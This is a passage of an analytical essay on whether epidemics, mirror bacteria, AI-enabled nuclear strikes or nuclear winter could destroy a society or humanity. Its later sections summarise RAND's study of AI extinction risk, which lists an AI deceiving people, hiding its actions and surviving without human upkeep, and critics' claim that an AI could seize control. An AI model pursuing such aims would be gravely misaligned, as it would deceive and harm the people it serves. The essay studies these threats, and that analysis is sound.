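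A stronger army does not reliably prevent conquest. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that a state's power was only weakly linked to its survival, and that states lying between two rivals were much more likely to die. Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to an international norm against conquest. In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) judges that this norm is crumbling, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a leading example. If that is right, fewer countries might be willing to keep recognizing a government in exile.

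Outside support made the largest difference in these cases. Norway and France regained their independence because Allied armies defeated Germany, with help from Norwegian and French ships and soldiers. The Home Army was far larger than Norway's resistance, but no friendly army could reach Warsaw. A refuge across a nearby border also helps, because fighters can rest and train there before returning. Norwegians had such a refuge in Sweden and Iraqi insurgents had one in Syria, but the Baltic partisans could hide only in their own forests.

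Organization lets a resistance replace its leaders and gives foreign governments someone to deal with. It also makes those leaders easier for an occupier to identify and arrest. The Soviets arrested Okulicki and the others when they came to talk. A movement without a clear leadership, like Iraq's insurgency, is harder to destroy but may be unable to negotiate, govern or order its members to stop fighting.

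Resistance also depends on what the occupier is unwilling to do. An occupier who wants taxes, steel and working railways has to leave most people alive and at work, and the resistance can hide among them. Germany needed French factories, so although it shot hostages in France, it mostly kept to this limit there. It did not in Warsaw, where it emptied a city of about a million people. An attacker with no use for the population would lack this reason for restraint, and a secret army can't survive without people to feed and hide it.

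## Why epidemics rarely kill every host

An infectious disease spreads from host to host, so it can reach people whom no bomb or occupying army would find. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century. But no known epidemic has killed everyone in a large country, and very few have wiped out an animal species.

### How many people one case infects

R0 is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. If R0 is 3, one case leads to three more, then nine, then 27. The growth slows as people die or become immune, because each patient meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. Once only a third of the population is still susceptible, each case infects one other person on average, and the number of cases starts to fall. But many people are sick by then, and they go on infecting others.

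A short formula gives the share of people who escape altogether. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives it for a large, well-mixed population, in which anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Let s be the share who never catch the disease. The others, a share of 1 − s, each pass the infection on R0 times on average, so the average person is exposed R0(1 − s) times. If the exposures fall at random, the chance of having none is exp(−R0(1 − s)). This chance must equal the share who escape:

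s = exp(−R0(1 − s))

| R0 | Still susceptible when cases peak | Never infected | Never infected, out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 42% | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 33% | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 20% | 0.7% | 56 million |

An epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect, but this protects few people in a well-mixed population if R0 is high. At an R0 of 5, more than 99% of people catch the disease, so most survivors are people who caught it and recovered. If it killed 90% of those infected, about 10.6% of the population would survive, and only 0.7% would have avoided infection.

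The formula also assumes that people do not replace contacts who have died or become immune. If survivors replace their dead contacts with living ones, the disease spreads for longer and fewer people escape it.

### Separate groups and changed habits

No real population is well mixed. People live in villages, valleys and islands, and a disease has to enter each group before it can spread there. Even then it may die out by chance, because the first patient may infect nobody. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* quotes a classic result that one case starts an epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R0, so at an R0 of 3, a third of introductions fail.

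Suppose each infected traveler who reaches a village has a two-in-three chance of starting an outbreak there. If one reaches each of 1,000 separate villages, about 333 villages escape. If three reach each village, about 37 escape, and if six do, only one or two. A village protected by distance can therefore lose that protection when a new road brings more visitors.

Diseases also persist less easily in small groups. In the 1950s the statistician Maurice Bartlett found that measles tended to disappear from smaller communities, which had too few susceptible people to sustain it. A visitor could later bring it back.

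People also change their habits when neighbors fall ill. *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* gives an example with an R0 of 1.8, in which about 27% of people would escape infection if nobody changed behavior, and fairly small reductions in contact raise this to 48%. At an R0 of 5, an equal proportional reduction would raise the share who escape only from 0.7% to about 2%. For many more to escape, people would have to cut their contacts much further, and keep doing so for as long as the disease was around.

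### The two Samoas in 1918

Isolation can protect a population from an epidemic, as it did in American Samoa during the influenza pandemic of 1918. The governor imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships, and the territory had no deaths from the pandemic while the quarantine lasted. In November, neighboring Western Samoa, which New Zealand administered, let passengers from an Auckland ship come ashore although some were sick. Western Samoa lost 19 to 22% of its people, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*.

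The populations were closely related, so the quarantine is by far the best explanation for the difference. Western Samoa's losses were also among the worst anywhere, which shows how dangerous isolation can be once it fails, because remote people may have little immunity to diseases that are common elsewhere.

Other places had mixed success. Australia held ships that had had a case on board. According to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*, Australia also held ships from badly affected countries for seven days, even if everyone seemed well. Long voyages helped, because an outbreak on board had often ended before the ship reached port. *Back to the Future*, a review of the lessons of 1918, credits the Australian quarantine with keeping out the deadly second wave until December. The quarantine also indirectly protected some Pacific islands that Australian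 ships supplied.

Alaska was remote and had several weeks' warning, but influenza still spread there from late October. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* finds that the first death in Cape Nome came after a health officer lifted a ship's quarantine early because the passengers had no symptoms. Authorities in Fiji and Tahiti made the same mistake.

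Four Pacific island governments used quarantine to delay the 1918 influenza virus or keep it out, but it reached all four after they lifted their restrictions, apparently with less severe effects. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* identifies only one area in the South Pacific where the virus was not reported between 1918 and 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa Islands of Fiji.

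### Why a less deadly strain can spread further

Biologists once widely expected diseases to become harmless over time, on the reasoning that a parasite that kills its host destroys its own home. The trade-off theory of virulence, which largely replaced this view, predicts that selection will favor whichever strain infects the most new hosts. Virulence here means how much harm an infection does. The number of new infections from one case is roughly

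infections per day × days the host stays infectious

Suppose a very deadly strain causes 0.4 new infections a day and kills its host after 11 days, for a total of 4.4. A somewhat milder strain that causes 0.3 a day for 22 days causes 6.6, so it replaces the deadlier one. A very mild strain, which the immune system controls easily, might cause 0.05 a day for 40 days, or only two. In this invented example, the strain with intermediate virulence causes the most infections, and it may still kill most of its hosts.

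The biologists Robert May and Roy Anderson stated in 1983 that a parasite can be expected to evolve toward harmlessness only if neither its transmission rate nor the length of the infection depends on how much harm it does (cited in Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). This condition often does not hold. Selection may also do little to make a pathogen less harmful to a species that contributes hardly anything to its spread, because the pathogen survives in other hosts whether that species lives or dies.

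### Myxomatosis in Australian rabbits

The best-known test of these ideas began in Australia in 1950. European rabbits had become a major pest there, so scientists released a South American virus that causes myxomatosis. The virus causes little more than a skin tumor in its natural host, a forest rabbit, but it killed 99.8% of infected European rabbits.

Even so, the release nearly failed. Scientists infected rabbits at five sites between March and November, but the virus spread poorly and seemed to die out. In December it reappeared, and mosquitoes carried it across much of southeastern Australia. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, write that it killed tens if not hundreds of millions of rabbits within a few months. The rabbit population fell by more than 90%.

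Within two years, slightly milder strains were dominant, although people kept releasing the original one. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that these strains still killed 90 to 99% of infected rabbits. They spread better because the rabbits lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. From 1951 to 1980, most of the strains scientists collected killed 60 to 95% of laboratory rabbits, typically after 17 to 28 days, compared with 10 to 12 days for the original strain.

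The rabbits also evolved resistance. The few that survived infection had plenty of food and few competitors, so they left many offspring, some of which inherited their resistance. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) combined the results of 37 trials in which researchers infected wild rabbits with known strains. In a 1961 trial, the original virus killed only 71% of rabbits from a district in Victoria. Resistance rose quickly for about ten years, leveled off, and rose again after fleas that also carry the virus became established in the 1970s.

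The virus did not become steadily less virulent. Strains from the 1990s severely suppressed the immune system, and some killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had. When Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues tested five strains collected in 2012 on fully susceptible rabbits, three killed every animal. They interpret this as the virus adapting to more resistant wild rabbits. Nobody has measured wild rabbits' resistance for almost 30 years, so it is hard to tell how it now compares with the virus's virulence.

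This is strong evidence that a widespread species can survive an extremely deadly disease. The same thing happened in Europe after a landowner released another strain in France in 1952. It is weaker evidence that evolution would protect people. Rabbits breed within their first year, so ten years allowed at least ten generations of selection, while ten human generations take about 250 years. Milder strains can evolve much faster, but they help only people who survive the first wave.

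A population must also last long enough to adapt. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, a modeling study, finds that adaptation saves a population from an infectious disease more often than from a constant stress that affects every individual, such as pollution. Some animals escape infection by chance, and their offspring sustain the population while resistance spreads.

### How disease has caused extinctions

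In the simplest models of a parasite with a single host species, the parasite always dies out before the host. As hosts become rare, infected animals meet fewer healthy ones, until each case causes less than one new infection on average. The ecologists de Castro and Bolker reviewed the exceptions in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005). They found that the causes of extinction most often reported in field studies were a population that was already small and a reservoir, another host in which the disease persists.

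A small population can disappear through bad luck. If each animal has an independent 2% chance of surviving a disease, a population of 50 has a 36% chance of losing every member, while a population of 10,000 will have about 200 survivors. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) describes an extreme case, a Polynesian land snail. Other causes had already removed the species from the wild when a parasite killed its last known members in London Zoo.

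A disease can persist while a vulnerable species dwindles if another species continues to carry it. Black rats reached Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, in 1899, and within ten years the island's two native rat species had apparently died out. Genetic traces of a blood parasite common in black rats appear in museum specimens of the native rats, but only in specimens collected after the black rats arrived. Disease is therefore a likely cause of the extinctions, though nobody can now test whether the parasite killed the native rats.

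In Hawaii, at least 12 species of land bird disappeared around 1900, about when people first detected bird malaria there. Several of the surviving species live only high in the mountains, where they escaped extinction because it is too cold for malaria to spread.

An epidemic can also eliminate its host species if each animal keeps meeting the same number of others as the population shrinks, but typically not if contacts fall in proportion to the population (Boldin and Kisdi 2016). Animals that seek out mates, for example, may keep finding them when few are left. Tasmanian devils, which are marsupials, suffer from a contagious cancer that spreads through bites, often during mating. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 article, warned that the cancer might drive the devils extinct, although it noted that no disease confined to one host species was known to have done so. The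 species survives, and McCallum and colleagues report that genes linked to resistance have evolved rapidly.

Disease has rarely been recorded as the cause of an extinction. One review that McCallum and colleagues cite attributed only 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions to it. The true number is probably higher, because a disease leaves little evidence once its host is extinct and often acts together with hunting or habitat loss.

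### The fungus that kills frogs

Chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, has done more damage to wildlife than any other known pathogen. Trade in amphibians spread it from Asia around the world during the twentieth century. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species. They classified 90 of these as extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and found that another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers.

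Several of the conditions for extinction were present together. The fungus infects many species, some of which tolerate it and act as reservoirs, and it persists in the environment. Many affected species lived only in small areas. Species with large ranges declined less severely, perhaps because some of their habitat did not suit the fungus. Of 292 surviving species with known trends, 60 showed signs of recovery, but most of these were small increases in single populations.

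The numbers are disputed. When Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) tried to reconstruct the study's evidence ratings for each species, more than half of the ratings changed, and many species dropped to the lowest grade, which rests on expert opinion alone. According to the study itself, fewer than 5% of the species had robust surveys from before and after the decline. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011) had earlier found, in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, that the disease was confirmed in only 14% of the species that the international list of threatened species described as at risk from it.

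Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied that the critics had looked at only four columns of the data and ignored much of the evidence in 454 references. They also pointed out that many frogs vanished before anyone had discovered the fungus, so requiring direct tests would exclude them. That is a good reason to use indirect evidence, but other researchers still need to be able to check how the experts weighed it. The figure of 501 is therefore uncertain, though both sides agree that the fungus has seriously harmed amphibians.

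Most amphibian species have survived even this fungus. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that scientists had found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 species they had sampled. If all 90 species presumed extinct are gone, they make up about 1% of the more than 8,400 known amphibian species.

### Eight billion people on every continent

People differ most from the lost species in their numbers and range. A disease can spread through the whole range of a frog species confined to one wet mountainside. People live in deserts, on the Arctic coast and on thousands of islands, and a disease that spreads well in one climate may do poorly in another. People also vary genetically, so a small fraction may resist an infection that kills nearly everyone else.

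Low population density gives people less protection than the simplest models suggest. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* finds that, for a range of human diseases, R0 changes little with population size. A villager may have as many close contacts as someone in a city. Separation between groups is more reliable because it can keep a disease from reaching some groups at all.

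Modern travel has weakened that separation. By 2009, commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* considered timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. That judgment proved too pessimistic in 2020, when New Zealand and several Pacific island countries closed their borders and kept COVID-19 out, or nearly out, for many months. They had warning from countries where the disease was already spreading. Like American Samoa in 1918, they also needed imported food and fuel, so they could not turn every ship away.

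Animal reservoirs are a more serious concern for survivors. Some human diseases also infect animals, and such a disease could return after the last human case. An isolated community might therefore have to stay isolated until it had a treatment or a vaccine.

The conditions behind most known extinctions largely do not apply to humanity, and natural disease is very unlikely to kill everyone. Humans have lived with such diseases for about 300,000 years, but that record is much weaker evidence about the risk from organisms that have never existed in nature.

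### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses one form of each of its main building blocks. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be artificial organisms built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause exceptional harm because the natural defenses of people, animals and plants might work poorly against them (Adamala et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). If they are right, mirror bacteria would be a common cause of failure across many species, including crops and livestock, and the variety that usually limits an epidemic would give less protection. The group concluded that mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms "should not be created," according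 to *The story of mirror life* (2025).

Two of the co-authors, writing for Think Global Health, put mirror cells 10 to 30 years away. Jack Szostak, another co-author, said they were probably "quite some ways off," and *The story of mirror life* gives estimates from 10 to 50 years. Biologists predict the danger from what they know about immunity and ecology, and nobody can test it directly without making the organism. But some of the scientists who signed the warning had spent years working toward mirror cells, so they had professional reasons to hope the risk was small. Kate Adamala, one of them, told Scientific American that mirror cells no longer depended on breakthroughs that might never come.

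After the group asked for a broad public discussion, scientists and policy specialists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists further meetings in Manchester and Singapore to examine the findings and discuss how to prevent the risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, but its recommendations do not bind governments or laboratories.

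## What a technology would need to leave nothing behind

Mirror bacteria might harm many species at once, but a weapon needs more than reach. To leave a society unable to retaliate or recover, a new technology might have to meet as many as seven conditions:

1. It reaches every asset that matters, including those the attacker doesn't know about.
2. It defeats hardened assets as well as exposed ones.
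3. It finishes before anyone can respond.
4. Nobody notices the preparations in time to counter them.
5. It works on every rival state.
6. The attacker can trust it without a full trial.
7. It keeps the survivors from rebuilding.

How strictly each one applies depends on the attacker's aim.

| Condition | To disarm | To subdue | To exterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches everything | every weapon that could retaliate, or every way to order its use | enough of the government and armed forces to take control | every community, however remote |
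| Defeats hardened assets | yes, silos and bunkers | only those that resistance depends on | yes, including shelters |
| Finishes before a response | yes, often within minutes | yes, if the country can retaliate | not if people can neither stop it nor hide |
| Prepared unnoticed | yes, unless the target has no good countermeasure | not always, since an open threat may work | yes, unless nobody could stop it |
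| Works on all rivals | every state that might retaliate | every state, if the aim is to rule the world | everyone |
| Trusted without a trial | yes, if the attacker fears retaliation | less, since an occupier can correct mistakes | less, if the attacker can strike again |
| Prevents rebuilding | as long as the target must stay disarmed | as long as the victor wants to rule | until no group can sustain itself |

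Unknown assets make the first condition much harder to meet, because an attacker cannot know how many launchers it has missed.

The sixth condition is that the attacker knows the technology will work. A technology that could destroy every missile on Earth might still go unused, because no leaders would risk their country on it unless they were sure it would work. A leader might also trust a technology that doesn't work and start a war that leaves much intact.

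### Seven chances of 70%

If a technology has a 70% chance of meeting each of the seven conditions independently, it has about an 8% chance (0.7^7) of meeting them all. This figure is easy to manipulate, since splitting each condition in two and giving each half a 70% chance would lower it to under 1%.

The assumption of independence is the more serious problem. Suppose a general advance has an even chance of occurring, and the technology has a 95% chance of meeting each condition with it and a 45% chance without it. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all seven is now about 35%, which is another case of common-cause failure.

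Some conditions also conflict. A huge fleet of radar satellites would help an attacker find mobile launchers, but the other side would see the fleet being deployed.

### Aschenbrenner's claim

Some writers expect superintelligence to be such a general advance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought a country two years ahead could then destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them, and that a lead of only months might be enough.

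Aschenbrenner suggested several ways this might happen. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also mentioned superhuman hacking and unknown technologies that might switch off warheads from afar.

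His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war while losing 31 of its own. But it could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any mobile Scud launchers, which only had to hide, fire and leave rather than hold ground against an advancing army as the tanks did.

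Aschenbrenner's second example is Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%. Most of the weapons were drones and cruise missiles, which fly much more slowly than ballistic missiles. If all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. Neither example tests the central forecast, which is about how quickly automated research could produce weapons that nobody has today.

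Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, accept that Aschenbrenner could be right but think nuclear arsenals may be hard to disable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) The weapons are old, simple and not connected to a network, and their locations are kept secret. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to hack.

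IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that using tiny drones to block missiles from launching is unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Even if each drone worked perfectly, the attacker would still need to know where to send it.

### Destroying the weapons or cutting off the orders

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy argue in detail that deterrence will probably survive. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they examined three ways to defeat it: destroying all the weapons, preventing leaders from ordering their use, and stopping the missiles in flight.

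To leave nothing behind, an attack on a nuclear arsenal would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at the same time as it destroyed the silos. Lalwani stresses that some countermeasures are cheap. A country can hang netting over its roads, build decoys, or attack the satellites that watch its launchers. A defender can therefore be well behind in AI and still make an attacker doubt its sensor data. The RAND researcher Edward Geist adds that AI could also improve deception, so better detection might not leave the attacker any more certain.

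Cutting off orders would be difficult, even though it involves fewer targets. The American network for nuclear command has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help cut off orders, and the hardest to assess. An intruder would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, and discovery could start the war the attacker hoped to win with few losses. The attacker could rehearse only on a copy of the network, and the copy's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about a closely guarded system.

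A cyberattack might still help the attacker by delaying retaliation while they hunted for the remaining launchers. Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter system are meant to allow retaliation even if such an attack succeeds.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's strongest point is about the decision to strike. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this, and then whether to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis, in an operation that nobody could have tested as a whole.

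### What a large AI lead might buy

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has been the main obstacle to a disarming strike. Much of the cost of building rockets and satellites comes from mental work that AI could do. At two American launch companies he examined, research and development accounts for 28 to 48% of spending, and sales, legal work and administration account for another 21 to 22%. The remaining 31 to 51% goes to making and launching the product.

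These figures only partly support Pimpale's forecast of a tenfold fall in costs. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To bring them down to a tenth, AI would also have to cut the cost of manufacturing and launching by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale thinks large savings are possible there too. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over very few units.

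*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* by Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of strike, because the attacker would have to find only a few submarines. Missiles fired from nearby could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders might need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a launch. Pimpale thinks that only the United States and China could attempt this, and that either would need two to five years after gaining a large enough lead. The attacker might also have to deal with the target's allies, such as Britain and France if China attacked the United States.

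A longer warning would favor the defender, so the dispute is largely about timing. For Winter-Levy, a dangerous window opens if an AI lead turns into military advantage faster than a threatened state adapts. He and Lalwani grant that a very rapid leap in AI could change their conclusion, though they expect testing, bureaucracy and political doubts to slow the military's use of AI.

The software part of Pimpale's forecast already looks cautious. He expected AI to complete software tasks that take several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Military hardware won't necessarily arrive ahead of schedule too. Pimpale notes that research eventually has to wait for people to run physical experiments, however capable the AI is.

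The two kinds of advance also differ in visibility. A country could use better AI to analyze the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rival might not notice. Filling the sea with new sensors or the sky with interceptors would improve the attacker's chances more, but the rival would see much of it and could respond. Spies could also expose the hidden kind, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived.

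The rival could respond by building more silos and submarines, keeping its forces on higher alert, or sabotaging the leader's AI program. It could also propose a treaty, but Pimpale points out that the leader would have little reason to sign one that helped only the rival. If the leader's costs had collapsed, new silos might cost the rival more to build than they would cost the leader to target.

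Several responses would protect deterrence but cause more accidents. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch and building systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states afraid of losing their weapons will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Governments have endorsed the principle of a "human in the loop," but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it.

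### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defense could make up for an imperfect first strike. In an earlier example, an attack with a 98% chance of destroying each of 200 missiles left an average of four and had only a 1.8% chance of leaving none. Suppose each surviving missile carries one warhead and a defense stops 96% of them. Each of the original missiles then has a 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.0008, chance of getting through, and the chance that none of the 200 does is 0.9992^200, or about 85%. Pimpale therefore treats missile defense as the part that makes the plan workable.

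He puts the present American defense against long-range missiles at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If failures are independent, firing four at one warhead has a 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96%, chance of stopping it, so the system could engage 11 warheads this way. The table shows how many interceptors it would take to have about a 90% chance of stopping every warhead. The last column is for the case where each warhead travels with four decoys that the defense can't tell from the real thing.

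| What survives the first strike | Warheads | Interceptors needed | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Four missiles | 4 | 19 | 95 |
| One Chinese submarine | 12 | 72 | 360 |
| One Russian submarine | 64 | about 515 | about 2,575 |

The interceptors would also have to be in the right place beforehand, and a submarine can fire from an unexpected direction.

The defense would have to work the first time it faced a real nuclear attack. Earlier tests might be poor preparation, because the other side has good reason to keep its best decoys secret. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a country could make its own missile tests misleading if it knew a rival's AI was learning from them. If there is a 10% chance that the system fails completely because it mistakes a new decoy for a warhead, or the reverse, adding interceptors cannot raise the chance of success above 90%.

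Firing missiles has usually cost less than defending against them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a defense system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. So many would be needed in orbit partly because satellites circle the Earth, and only a small fraction would be near any launch site at a given moment.

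In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. He says building more interceptors becomes rational if their price falls to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. A defender who fired eight interceptors at each missile would then still spend eight times as much as the attacker. The comparison favors the defender much more if it faces only a few missiles that survived a first strike.

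Even a perfect missile defense would not stop weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and a state might hide a weapon in enemy territory in advance. Goldstein and Salib describe a more desperate option, in which a weaker state threatens to explode a hidden stockpile on its own land, hoping that the climate damage would reach its enemy.

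### Famine after a nuclear war

That threat depends on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if burning cities sent soot high into the atmosphere. Rain could not wash the soot out at that height, so it might block sunlight and damage harvests for years. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia, with Alan Robock and others, estimated how many people would starve by the end of the second year.

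| Imagined war | Soot, in millions of tons | Killed by the attacks | Dead from famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and their allies | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that each keeps as many people alive as it can on a minimum ration. They use a world population of 6.7 billion, so about a billion people would survive the largest war. Countries such as Australia, which normally grow far more grain than their people eat, would do best.

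The amount of soot is the most disputed number. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot rose high enough to cause lasting cooling. In 2025, a committee of the U.S. National Academies reviewed the subject and stressed that the fires and their effects are highly uncertain. The number of deaths would also depend on factors set in advance in the model, such as whether countries kept trading and how much animal feed went to people.

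*Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists 10 million deaths and the death of a tenth of the world's population among the proposed thresholds for a global catastrophe. The largest famine would far exceed both and still leave more people alive than lived on Earth in 1800.

An attacker that disarmed its enemy perfectly might still starve if the attack burned enough cities. Many silos and launcher bases are far from large cities, so a strike limited to them could produce much less soot. Pimpale expects accurate weapons with small warheads to reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which would make leaders more willing to consider such a strike.

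### RAND's study of extinction

The 2025 RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI could kill everyone, a harder goal than disarmament, and leaves aside whether it would want to. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

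They found no plausible way to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. That is too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that ended the dinosaurs. Vermeer thinks that explosions, fallout and nuclear winter together would probably still leave survivors who could rebuild the population.

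The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The researchers thought engineered diseases could probably kill an even larger share of those infected. The main obstacle to extinction would be reaching the communities that cut themselves off once they knew what was happening.

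How the 800,000 survivors are spread out matters as much as their number. If the disease killed at random, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, while a metropolitan area of ten million would have 1,000. Many survivors might never find one another or grow enough food. Isolated communities that escaped infection would have a much better chance, since they would keep their families, tools and organization.

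Heating the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The researchers concluded that certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the Earth uninhabitable if someone released a few hundred million tons, less than the world's annual plastic production. But an AI would have to organize chemical production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose long enough to succeed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat," though the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute.

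In every scenario, an AI would need four things. It would have to:

- aim at extinction;
- control the physical systems involved;
- persuade or deceive people into helping and keep its actions hidden;
- survive without people to maintain it.

The last requirement is severe today, because data centers would lose power soon after the people who run the grid died. It would matter less in a world full of capable robots.

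The report also considered combined attacks. The survivors of one disaster would be fewer and less able to withstand another, so assessing each method separately can make extinction look harder to cause than it is.

### The critics of the study

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, published a reply the next month, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The group objects that the study gives no reason why a superintelligence would restrict itself to three methods that people already know. It argues that people cannot reliably set an upper limit on the danger by trying to predict what something much smarter than them would do.

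One reader answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should have described a method that works. RAND's calculations are useful for checking a specific proposal, such as nuclear winter, but they can't place a limit on inventions nobody has thought of. We also can't judge how likely such an invention is just because it is possible.

The group's other main objection is that an AI could take control without killing everyone. The group notes that the Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI that had taken power could exterminate people later, by any means and at any speed.

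Rotterdam is a weak example of conquest by a small blow. German troops were already in the city, and the Dutch army was losing. The queen and her ministers had escaped to London, and Allied armies later freed the country. But the liberation also supports the critics, because a ruler of the whole world would face no foreign army.

### Winning without destroying everything

The same objection applies to conflicts between states, since a victor may want obedience more than destruction. It might coerce the survivors, wear down the defenses first, or accept some retaliation.

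Coercion has worked poorly against countries that keep nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet can't make it give way on what it cares about most. But nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib infer that a country with a large AI lead might win proxy wars and leave its rivals safe at home but with much less influence abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this kind of lead "subnuclear dominance."

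An attacker could instead weaken a rival gradually, making sure that no single step seemed worth a nuclear war. This is a serious possibility, but unlike a single blow, it gives the rival time to notice, build new weapons and look for allies. The attacker also has to guess which step will provoke retaliation.

Pimpale suggests that a country might openly build the means for a disarming strike and persuade its rival to surrender without a war. The rival, like the attacker, would have trouble judging a system that nobody had fully tested, so it might surrender to one that would have failed or resist one that would have worked. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two countries could each expect to win the same war.

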